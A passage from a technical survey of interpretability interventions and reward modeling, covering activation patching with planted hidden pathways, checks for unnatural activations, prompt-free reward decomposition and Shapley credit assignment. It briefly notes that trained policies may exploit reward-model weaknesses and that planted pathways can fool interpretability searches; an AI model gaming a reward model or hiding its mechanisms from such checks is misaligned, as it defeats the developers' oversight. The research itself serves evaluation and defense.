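The high scores for the easier pathways are limited evidence, because those pathways push individual neurons out of range, which is exactly what clamping corrects. Liu and Chen call these cases sanity checks. On in-range pathways, clamping scored 0.94 for the agreement task in GPT-2, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Fitting a surface first raised those lower scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, except on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.48. In-range pathways combine ordinary values in an unnatural way, like the mixed points outside the disc, so checking each neuron separately misses them.

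Clamping also replaces activations, so later components may compensate for the change, as in self-repair, which would distort the score. Clamping also misses pathways that run through attention or other positions. Individual results were also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

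### Searches that find the shortcut

Hidden pathways matter more when an algorithm searches for the intervention. DAS adjusts its directions until swapping activations along them produces the desired answer, and the search does not favor the pathway the model normally uses. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the easier pathways, 81% to 100% of its successful interventions on the gender task depended mainly on planted units. On the agreement task, where the natural signal was stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

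They also ran a search that excluded the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which activations varied most. In GPT-2 with the easier pathways, this search still changed the answer in 12% to 26% of the gender examples, and every success depended mainly on planted units. A researcher who didn't know about the pathways might have concluded that the model stores gender in the remaining directions.

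Penalising unnatural activity in the later layers made the ordinary search use planted units far less often. In GPT-2, the share of successes on the gender task that used them fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, where 92–100% of the remaining successes still used planted units. The same risk could affect other optimised replacements, including the constants of optimal ablation, but Liu and Chen did not test those.

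### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models. They counted a success as suspect if it scored above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. At most 0.8% of successes from standard patching and ordinary DAS were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were suspect in Qwen2.5-7B.

The restricted search gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, it excluded only the most variable direction and the one DAS had found, and none of its 2,232 successes were suspect. The simplest explanation is that the natural signal extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the agreement task were suspect (49 of 154), and the share was about the same when the search excluded the four most variable directions (47 of 155).

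All the suspect cases in Qwen2.5-7B came from interventions at the final word of the prompt and involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range. The altered activations were 2.5 to 7 times as far from the fitted surface as those from ordinary patching at the same position, so a distance check would have flagged these cases. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody planted the pathways or can switch them off.

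The low figure for GPT-2 and Pythia is evidence only against routes that push neurons out of range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-route successes through easier pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways, so a model could rely heavily on unnatural combinations and still pass. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends separately checking whether a feature belongs to the model's natural pathway, even when its label and its effect on the output seem right.

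### Making replacements more natural

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS training that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the desired values. In a simulated task, training with this term alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance explained 73% of the variation in how well the learned directions worked on other classes. This is a practical reason to prefer natural-looking replacements, though Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

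Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, instead train a generative model on one billion activations from a language model. It is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. During training, it receives a blend of a real activation z and noise ε,

(1 − t)z + tε,

and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the activation to the noise. It can then go the other way in small steps. To repair an altered activation, Luo and colleagues blend it with an equal share of noise (t = 0.5) and remove the noise in 20 steps. The result keeps much of the original content but looks more like a natural activation.

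To test the method, the researchers repaired natural activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and put them back. This raised the model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. When the researchers added a vector to steer the model towards a topic or personality trait, the method also made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect.

These results show that the repaired activations do less damage, but not that they work through the mechanisms the model normally uses. The diffusion model handles one position in one layer at a time, without access to the rest of the prompt. Unlike an image inpainter, which fits its filling to the surroundings, it only makes each activation plausible by itself, so the result may still conflict with the other activations. Luo and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model could also flag unusual activations,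 but they did not test this.

### A distance threshold for reward models

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, includes an automatic warning based on distance. The library records activations from normal runs and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the coordinates vary together. It then measures each replacement a by its Mahalanobis distance,

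D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)],

and flags it if D is greater than 2. It classes a flagged replacement as pernicious if it changes the reward by at least 10% of the original difference between the two responses, and as harmless otherwise.

Applied literally, the formula's threshold of 2 would flag almost every activation, including natural ones. That threshold makes sense for a single number, since about 95% of values from a bell curve lie within two standard deviations of the mean. But the average of D² over natural activations equals the number of coordinates. Activations in the models Nadaf studied have 4,096 coordinates, so a typical natural activation has a D of about √4096 = 64.

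The second step would then label every replacement with a large effect as pernicious, including those that correctly identify an important component, because the size of an effect doesn't show which route produced it. In the three-unit network, the patch that used the hidden unit and the patch that used a natural one both changed the answer. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation and does not report how often its warnings are right. Even with a better threshold, a low Mahalanobis distance would be weak evidence that a result is genuine, because the measure scored anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82 in Liu and Chen's tests.

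### Closeness to the original value

Closeness can also mean that a replacement resembles the value it replaces. An activation from an unrelated prompt is one the model produces by itself, but it may be far from the original. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this distance affects how much a component's measured importance depends on the rest of the network.

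Suppose the output is the component's value multiplied by a value from the rest of the network. On the original prompt this is 2 × 3 = 6, and on a matched prompt it is 1 × 1 = 1. Putting the component's matched value into the original run lowers the output from 6 to 3, an effect of 3. Putting its original value into the matched run raises the output from 1 to 2, an effect of 1. The difference between the two effects is the product of the changes in the two values, (2 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 2, so it shrinks quickly as the prompts become more alike. If the network added the two values instead, the effects would be equal however much the prompts differed.

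In GPT-2 small, the two directions of replacement gave almost identical rankings of attention heads when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural (correlation 0.996). In the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the matched prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15. Closely matched prompts therefore make the ranking depend less on the direction of the test, but they also cause the test to miss components that process what the prompts share.

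The 2026 evidence supports keeping replacement activations close to those the model produces by itself to reduce some kinds of distortion. But closeness does not show that an intervention used the model's normal mechanism. Showing that requires a test of the later layers, and the available tests still miss many unnatural combinations of activations.

### Zero and mean ablation

Liu and Chen tested full patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, but not zero or mean ablation. Their percentages don't carry over to ablation, because researchers usually patch to produce a particular answer and ablate to measure damage. Replacing an activation with an off-distribution constant could inflate the measured damage by disrupting later layers, or hide damage by activating a backup component.

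Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested mean ablation in image classifiers. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a vector to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same vector with its coordinates shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed. If it does as much damage, the damage isn't evidence that the block's information mattered.

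In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with another method of passing information between image patches, ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled control vectors lowered it by almost the same amount, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. In two models that use only attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy more than the control did, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T. This contrast is partly because MambaVision loses so little accuracy from ablating any single block. Relative to the total drop in accuracy, the effect of lost information was about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T.

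When Kousar and Zia removed all the MambaVision blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block separately, and far greater than with shuffled vectors. The blocks did carry information the model needed, but when only one was removed, the others could largely make up for the loss.

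## Removing the prompt from a reward model

Developers use reward models to choose the best of several responses, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x should reflect how well the response answers the prompt, but part of it may favor certain responses, such as long ones, whatever the prompt. Separating the two parts requires choosing something to replace the prompt, as with input features. It is also harder because most reward scores have no fixed zero.

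### Scores with a free constant

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which converts the scores of two responses to the same prompt into a probability:

P(y1 preferred to y2, given x) = exp r(x, y1) / [exp r(x, y1) + exp r(x, y2)] = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. If the gap between the scores is 0, the model predicts an even split. If the gap is 1, it predicts that 73% of choices will favour y1, and if the gap is 3, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

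Now add a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x. The constant can differ between prompts. The new gap is

[r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2),

so no predicted preference changes. A model that scores two responses 5 and 4 fits the data exactly as well as one that scores them 105 and 104. Preference data therefore can't determine c(x).

The most obvious definition of a prompt-free reward is a response's average score over the prompts that could have led to it. But adding a constant to every score under one prompt can change which response has the higher average. Suppose the model scores response A at 1 and response B at 0 under each of two prompts. A comes from prompt 1 in 90% of cases and from prompt 2 in the other 10%, while B comes from prompt 2 in 90% of cases and from prompt 1 in the other 10%. Their average scores are 1 and 0. If we add 10 to every score under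 prompt 2, A's average becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 and B's becomes 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. B now has the higher average, although the model still scores A higher under both prompts.

Averaging both responses over the same prompts would solve this problem, because c(x) would raise both averages equally. But the average could still mislead. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. One response scores 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The other scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first response averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better on 99.9% of prompts.

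In Mao and colleagues' example, the average misleads because one gap is enormous. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 20 already makes the predicted preference practically certain, so the data hardly limit how much larger the gap can grow, while the average grows in proportion to it. Mao and colleagues blame the free constant, but both responses have the same distribution of prompts, so the constants cancel.

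### The prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues average preferences instead of scores. Let Δ(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) be the reward gap between responses y1 and y2 under prompt x. They split this gap into a prompt-free gap g, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related gap, Δ(x) − g. They describe g as reflecting which response the model prefers when the prompt is unknown, and the prompt-related gap as the extra information about preference that the prompt provides.

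If g contains the whole preference that the model has without the prompt, subtracting it should leave no preference on average. This gives the definition of g:

average of σ(Δ(x) − g) = ½, over prompts x that are likely given both responses.

The definition comes from a requirement about information. Each predicted preference is treated as a random label, which is 1 with the probability that the model gives to y1. The label from the prompt-related gap should have no mutual information with the label that would be predicted if the prompt were unknown. A useless split also meets this requirement. If the prompt-related gap is infinitely large and g is infinitely negative for every pair, the first label is always 1, and a constant carries no information. Mao and colleagues therefore also require the prompt-related label to be as uncertain as possible, so it must be 1 half of the time. Setting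 the average to ½ for every pair of responses meets both requirements. Their proof shows that this split is a solution, but not that it is the only one.

In the example with the score of 1,000,000, the definition gives g = −0.998, a preference for the second response. The huge gap can add at most 0.001 to the average, because σ never exceeds 1.

The drawback is that prompt-free gaps don't always add up. Suppose that, across three equally likely prompts, one response beats a second by 0, 0 and 3, and the second beats a third by 0, 3 and 0. The prompt-free gap is 0.84 in both comparisons, and these add up to 1.68. But the first response beats the third by 0, 3 and 3, which gives a prompt-free gap of 2.16. So g describes a pair of responses, and we can't always give each response its own prompt-free reward that explains all the gaps.

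No formula gives g directly, but a binary search finds it quickly, because raising g always lowers the average. If scores lie between 0 and 4, g must lie between −4 and 4. The search first tries the midpoint, 0. If the average is above ½, g must be higher, so the search continues between 0 and 4. Otherwise it continues between −4 and 0. Each step halves the interval, so ten steps narrow it to less than 0.01, and the method needs no second reward model.

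### Which prompts are likely?

The definition uses conditional resampling, since it averages over prompts that fit the two responses. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a prompt is proportional to

P(x) × P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x),

which is how common the prompt is, multiplied by the probability that it would lead to each response. If the responses come from a language model that the researcher can run, these probabilities are products of next-token probabilities. The researcher can draw prompts from the dataset, calculate the weights once and reuse them throughout training.

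For long responses, this calculation is likely to put almost all the weight on the original prompt. Suppose each response has 100 tokens, and the original prompt makes every token 5% more likely than other prompts do. Together, the two responses are 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely under the original prompt as under any other. Among 100 equally common prompts, the original gets over 99% of the weight. The search then returns almost the full gap as g, so almost none of it counts as prompt-related. The same thing happens with text when BERT restores a deleted word from its context.

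For datasets whose response probabilities aren't available, Mao and colleagues use a shortcut. They draw K prompts, always including the original, give the original a fixed weight p, and divide the remaining 1 − p equally among the others. The equation for g becomes

p × σ(Δ(original) − g) + (1 − p) × [average of σ(Δ(x) − g) over the other prompts] = ½.

Suppose the gap is 3 under the original prompt and 1 under every other prompt.

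| Weight p | Equation | Prompt-free gap g | Prompt-related gap under the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ(1 − g) = ½ | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | ½ σ(3 − g) + ½ σ(1 − g) = ½ | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | σ(3 − g) = ½ | 3 | 0 |

In the middle row, g = 2 works because σ(1) and σ(−1) add up to 1. The reward model and its scores are the same in every row, but the share of the gap that counts as prompt-related falls from two thirds to none. With p = 1/K, the original prompt has the same weight as every other prompt, which is independent resampling. As p approaches 1, the rule approaches conditional resampling for a response that fits only one prompt. Mao and colleagues call p = 1 pessimistic, because it treats every preference as prompt-free unless other prompts show otherwise. They don't include p in their list of method-specific settings, although a reader would need it to interpret the size of a published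 prompt-free gap.

### Do reward models ignore the prompt?

A Bradley-Terry reward model can reduce its training loss without using the prompt much. A preference dataset rarely contains the same pair of responses under two different prompts, so a model that learns which response in each pair looks better will fit most of the data. To see whether this happens, Mao and colleagues took QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on standard tests, and two of the datasets it was trained on. They replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The reward gaps between paired responses stayed centred on their original values.

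Because this test compares gaps, the free constant can't affect it. A stable gap shows that the model's preference between the two responses hardly depended on the prompt. It doesn't prove that the model didn't use the prompt at all, since a model that detected the mismatch could give both responses a very low score without changing the gap. Some stability is reasonable, because a clear response may be better than a garbled one under any prompt. But most pairs have little to do with a random prompt, so a strong preference for one response over the other is hard to justify by how well it answers.

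Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to choose training examples. They calculate this gap, g, as the preferred response's advantage over the rejected one, and divide the values in each batch into a low and a high group. The model trains on pairs below a moving threshold between the groups, and the rest return to the dataset for later. If g is high, the model can rank the pair correctly without the prompt, and more training on it might strengthen a bias. If g is negative, training must either teach the model to use the prompt or reduce its bias toward the rejected response.

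Mao and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.82 for a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and from 0.66 to 0.75 for one based on Mistral 7B. RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data, reached 0.77 and 0.70. In a separate test, they used reward models to pick the best of 32 responses, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

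Two smaller tests planted a known bias:

- In a length-biased dataset, people had preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 50.6% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 55.8% when it trained on pairs with low prompt-free gaps first. With ordinary training, g rose quickly for pairs in which the preferred response was longer and fell for the others, as it should if it detects a preference for length.
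- In an adversarial dataset, the researchers copied half of the pairs, reversed the preference and added an instruction to be as short or as long as possible, so that the reversed preference was correct. Ordinary training scored 46.4%, compared with 52.0% on the original pairs alone. The new method scored 51.6%. It did so partly by giving priority to the original pairs, so the result doesn't prove that the model learned to follow the added instruction.

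The results are evidence that g can find pairs that a model gets right for the wrong reasons. They are weaker evidence that g divides the reward correctly, because a cruder measure that also picked out pairs with a length bias might improve training just as much.

Mao and colleagues name the additive form as their main limitation. Suppose a reward multiplies a response's relevance by its length, and two responses have lengths of 2 and 1. If both have a relevance of 1 under one prompt, they score 2 and 1, a gap of 1. If both have a relevance of 0.1 under another prompt, the gap is 0.1. The preference for length is the same under both prompts, but no single number added to the gap can represent it. Mao and colleagues therefore advise against using the prompt-related part directly as a score. In their simulation of such a reward, most pairs in which the preferred response was shorter still had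 lower values of g, so the method can help to select training pairs even when the split is inaccurate.

### Empty, random and likely prompts

A reward model might score two answers to "Explain photosynthesis to a six-year-old", one simple and one technical. An empty prompt works like a fixed baseline, and the scores then reflect the model's default preference, which may be for the more detailed answer. With a random prompt, such as a request to fix some code, both answers are irrelevant, and the difference between their scores may reflect little except a preference for length or tone. A likely prompt, such as a request for exam notes on photosynthesis, keeps both answers relevant and tests whether the preference changes with the audience.

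The choice between an empty and a random prompt can reverse a conclusion. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models for mathematics that don't use the Bradley-Terry formula. Their scores estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so they have no free constant. A language model wrote eight solutions to each question, and the reward model picked one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions. Outcome models judge a solution as a whole, while process models judge each step.

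| Reward model | Without a reward model | Original question | Question deleted | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Skywork 7B, process | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |

The four reward models kept between 61% and 89% of their benefit when the question was deleted, but three of them lost all of it when the question was replaced with another. Deletion alone would suggest that the question hardly matters, while replacement alone would suggest that the models can't work without it.

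Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent rather than whether it follows from the question. This fits the results, but deleting the question probably removes less information than it seems to. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers from its question, so the model can recover much of the question from the solution. Swapping in a different question adds false information, which is spoofing. Changing only the numbers in a question disturbed the smallest model's scores more than swapping the whole question did. A model that ignored the question could not react this way. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these models can often do without the question, but not that they ignore it when they have it.

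Swapping in random prompts barely changed QRM-Llama3-8B's reward gaps, but it made the mathematics models useless for choosing a solution. Whether a reward model ignores the prompt therefore depends on the model and the task, even under the same removal rule, which limits what we can conclude from QRM-Llama3-8B.

### Prompts matched to the responses

A researcher can avoid irrelevant prompts by writing several prompts that suit the same set of responses. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) builds a benchmark of 1,097 tasks this way. For each task, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the best of the four. For defining armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one.

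This design makes it possible to calculate exactly what a reward model would score if it ignored the prompt. Such a model ranks the four responses in the same order under every prompt, so it gets each pair right under one response's prompt and wrong under the other's, for an accuracy of 50%. The response it ranks first is the right choice under only one of the four prompts, so it picks the best response 25% of the time. Among the 24 reward models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested, the highest scores were 69.97% for pairs and 49.27% for picking the best of four. These are about 40% and 32% of the way from the scores for ignoring the prompt to a perfect score.

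Current reward models therefore use the prompt, but often not enough to override a general preference. The benchmark covers only differences in style, so it doesn't measure how well reward models use a prompt to judge facts or reasoning. Language models also wrote all of its responses and tailored prompts.

Matched prompts can also reveal unwanted sensitivity to the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, which is the equivalent of counterfactual ablation. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave systematically higher scores under prompts with white or male attributes, and the size of the difference depended on which prompt had produced the response.

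Suppose a response written for the male version of a prompt scores 0.5 higher under that version than under the female one, and a response written for the female version scores 0.1 higher under the male one. If both responses had shifted equally, the shift could be due entirely to the free constant c(x), and it would have no effect on GRPO, a training method that only compares responses to the same prompt. But the two shifts differ by 0.4, which c(x) can't explain. The gap between the two responses changes with the demographic attribute, so GRPO would reward the language model for writing differently for men and women. An auditor who reported only the average shift would miss this difference and include a shift that has no effect on training.

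### Methods that keep the prompt

Splitting a reward into named objectives, such as quality and length, removes no input, so it needs no removal rule. The same is true of some methods that divide the model's internal representation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the combined representation of prompt and response into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the network is trained to prevent this. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) penalises a reward model for carrying information about biases the developer has named, such as length or flattery. Neither method separates prompt-free reward from prompt-related reward. Flattery, for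 example, is a bias that can depend on the opinion a user expressed in the prompt, while clear writing is a real quality that a response can have under any prompt.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, come closer to the question of what the prompt contributes, also without replacing it. They train a decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from the response alone. The squared error s of this prediction is low if the response reveals what the prompt asked. When they train the reward model, they replace the gap r1 − r2 in the Bradley-Terry formula with

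(r1 − r2) + k × (s1 − s2),

where y1 is the preferred response and k sets the strength of the effect. To fit the same preferences, the reward has to fall by k × s, so responses with a large error lose reward.

In the exact version of Mao and colleagues' method, if a pair of responses reveals its prompt, conditional resampling puts nearly all the weight on that prompt and counts the gap as prompt-free. Lu and colleagues instead treat revealing the prompt as a sign that a response is on topic. Their interpretation is more natural for judging relevance, but a response could also get a low error by repeating the question. They acknowledge that their score may favour responses that are on topic but factually wrong.

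Lu and colleagues' decoder had a lower error on an original response than on a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones (48.7%), so its signal provides different information from people's choices. Adding this signal to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B raised its RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. The reward model's accuracy at comparing long responses that stayed on topic with long ones that drifted rose from 50.0% to 64.2%. The results are for the best-performing value of k, which favours the method somewhat. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.73% to 88.24%, because the best response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which may reveal little about what the user asked.

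## Dividing a reward among parts of a response or among agents

A reward model usually scores a response only when it is complete. If a 200-word answer gets a 2, the score doesn't show which words earned it. Working that out is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 credit assignment methods for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Some of them remove part of the response and measure how the reward changes, so they need a rule for filling the gap. Researchers who train teams of agents had to choose such a rule earlier, for removing actions rather than words.

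### SCAR

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of a response its Shapley value. The pieces are tokens in short responses, phrases in medium ones and sentences in long ones. The value v(S) of a set of pieces S is the reward model's score when only those pieces are present. To save computation, *SCAR* uses Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that varies the pieces within one grammatical group while keeping or removing every other group as a whole.

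The language model receives the credit for each piece at the point where it finished writing that piece. In one film review with a total reward of 10, the credit was 4.0 for "moving" and 2.2 for "powerful", but negative for words in "disturbing to sit through".

Cao and colleagues say that v(S) could ideally be the expected reward when the policy (the language model in training) rewrites the missing pieces. In practice, they fill the gaps with blank spaces and define v(∅) as 0.

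Even the ideal leaves a choice between independent and conditional resampling, because a language model writes from left to right. The policy can replace a missing last sentence with one that fits everything before it, but it would normally replace a missing first sentence without using the text that follows. This makes the resampling independent of the later text. Conditional resampling would have to weight each replacement by how likely the policy is to continue it with the sentences that were kept. As with prompts, a long continuation would put nearly all the weight on the original first sentence, so that sentence would get hardly any credit.

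### A two-sentence example

Suppose a user asks how to fix a slow internet connection, and the model answers with two sentences:

- A: "Restart the router."
- B: "If that fails, call your provider."

The reward model scores the whole answer at 2. With the missing sentence replaced by blanks, it scores A alone at 0.5 and B alone at −1, because "that" in B no longer refers to anything. The table shows each sentence's credit when v(∅) is defined as 0, when v(∅) is the reward model's score for a blank response (here −3), and when the policy rewrites the missing sentences.

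| Removal rule | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks, with v(∅) defined as 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Blanks, with v(∅) scored by the model | −3 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Resampling from the policy | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In the first row, for example, A gets ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (2 − (−1)) = 1.75. A's share is seven times B's in the first row, less than twice B's in the second and three times B's in the third.

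Changing v(∅) from 0 to −3 adds 3 to the total, and the Shapley value divides this equally, so each sentence gains 1.5. The new total, 5, is the improvement over a blank page. Under policy resampling the total is only 1.2, because the policy usually writes something reasonable. The resampling credits measure how much better each sentence is than what the policy would typically have written.

Defining v(∅) as 0 also makes the credits depend on a constant in preference-trained reward models that the preference data can't determine. If we subtract 1 from every score for this prompt, no predicted preference changes, but A's credit falls to 1.25 and B's falls from 0.25 to −0.25. Cao and colleagues present negative credits as an advantage over methods based on attention weights, which can't be negative, but in this example the sign of B's credit depends on the constant. Scoring the blank response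 with the same reward model would fix this, because the constant would cancel.

### What the proof of policy invariance covers

Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR doesn't change which policy is optimal. SCAR replaces a share α of the final reward with credits and pays the rest at the end, so a response earns

α × (sum of credits) + (1 − α) × r(x, y).

The credits add up to r(x, y) for any α, so every policy has the same expected reward as before, and the best policy does not change.

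This proof uses only the sum of the credits. It would also hold if the credits were random but added up to the right total, or if the first word got the whole reward. The proof therefore can't show that blanks are a good replacement or that the credits are fair.

The sum can differ from r(x, y) by a constant that depends only on the prompt, because this shifts every policy's expected reward equally. Setting v(∅) to the score of a blank response could break this condition. If the blank response is as long as the original, and longer blanks score lower, then longer responses would receive more total reward. Defining v(∅) as 0 avoids this.

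Under policy resampling, v(∅) is the policy's own average reward. If training treated it as part of the reward to maximise, every policy would earn 0 on average, so the trainer has to hold it fixed during each update.

The proof also compares total rewards, but SCAR trains with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that evaluates each token by the rewards from that token onwards. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual reason for leaving out earlier rewards, which is that an action can't affect them. In SCAR an action can affect an earlier reward, because A's credit depends on which sentence follows.

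Suppose the model could write B′, "Call your provider", instead of B. B′ makes sense by itself and scores 1 with A blanked out, but the answer AB′ scores only 1.5 because it doesn't explain how the two steps relate.

| Second sentence | Reward for the whole answer | Credit for A | Credit for the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: "If that fails, call your provider." | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| B′: "Call your provider." | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

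The answer with B is better and has the higher total credit. But when the model chooses its second sentence, training counts only the credit still to come, which is 0.25 for B and 1 for B′, so it favours B′. With α = 0.8, the value that Cao and colleagues used in two of their three tasks, the figures are 0.6 and 1.1, which still favour B′. The optimal policy hasn't changed, but the training algorithm no longer moves towards it. Blanks make this worse by penalising words that link a sentence to the one before.

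One could avoid the problem by crediting each sentence with the rise in v when the model adds it to the text so far. A would get 0.5, B would get 1.5 and B′ would get 1, so training would favour B. This method doesn't average over orders as the Shapley value does, but it requires scores only for the beginnings of responses.

### Results

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with three other ways of distributing the same reward: giving it all at the end, splitting it equally among the tokens, or dividing it in proportion to the reward model's attention weights (a method called ABC). They trained GPT-2 small to write positive film reviews, a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to give helpful answers. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis proposal by one of SCAR's creators, lists the average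 rewards on test prompts.

| Task | All at the end | Equal parts | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

These scores come from the same reward models that supplied the credits, so part of the gain could come from exploiting those models' weaknesses. SCAR's advantage was smaller when separate language models judged the outputs. They preferred its summaries to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons, and its answers in 56.3%.

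All four methods give the same total reward, so the invariance argument applies to all of them. Their final rewards still differed widely, so the argument is little help in predicting the results of actual training. The experiments are good evidence that SCAR's credits are useful, but they don't support using blanks in particular, because Cao and colleagues did not compare blanks with any other replacement.

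A thousand training steps on summaries took 48 GPU hours when the pieces were tokens and 7 when they were phrases. The rewards were similar, though Cao and colleagues could do only one run with tokens.

### Can a reward model score part of a response?

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR assumes the reward model can judge incomplete text. Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (*Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, 2026) object that standard preference-trained reward models can't do this because they learn from complete responses. Zhang makes the same criticism of earlier methods and presents SCAR as the solution, but a response full of blanks is also unlike anything in the training data.

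Nath and colleagues avoid the problem by working on search queries, which are still valid queries after a phrase is removed. The reward measures how well the query finds the right products. In their example, adding "coats" to the other phrases raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.72. They test only groups of neighbouring phrases, because skipping the middle of a query would produce fragments. On a fashion search task, their method reached a given quality in about 400 training steps, compared with more than 800 for GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit.

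Each phrase's credit sets its share of the response's advantage, which is the response's reward compared with the average for the same prompt. When the advantage is negative, a phrase with 80% of the credit takes 80% of the penalty, which is odd because the most useful phrase in a poor query is penalized the most.

*ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that sentences are unsuitable players for a Shapley game. The members of a coalition have no order, but swapping two sentences usually changes the meaning of a response. The paper argues that this weakens the theoretical case for dividing a reward among sentences or tokens.

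This goes too far as a criticism of the mathematics. Shapley's theorem needs only a value for every subset, and SCAR provides one by leaving the kept sentences in their original order. The theorem's symmetry condition applies to players that contribute equally to every set, and doesn't require all players to be interchangeable. But the objection does identify a weakness in the interpretation, because half of B's credit comes from an ordering that puts "If that fails" before anything that could fail. *SSVPO* addresses such problems in mathematical reasoning with "Sequential Shapley Values", which measure a step's contribution by reordering the steps.

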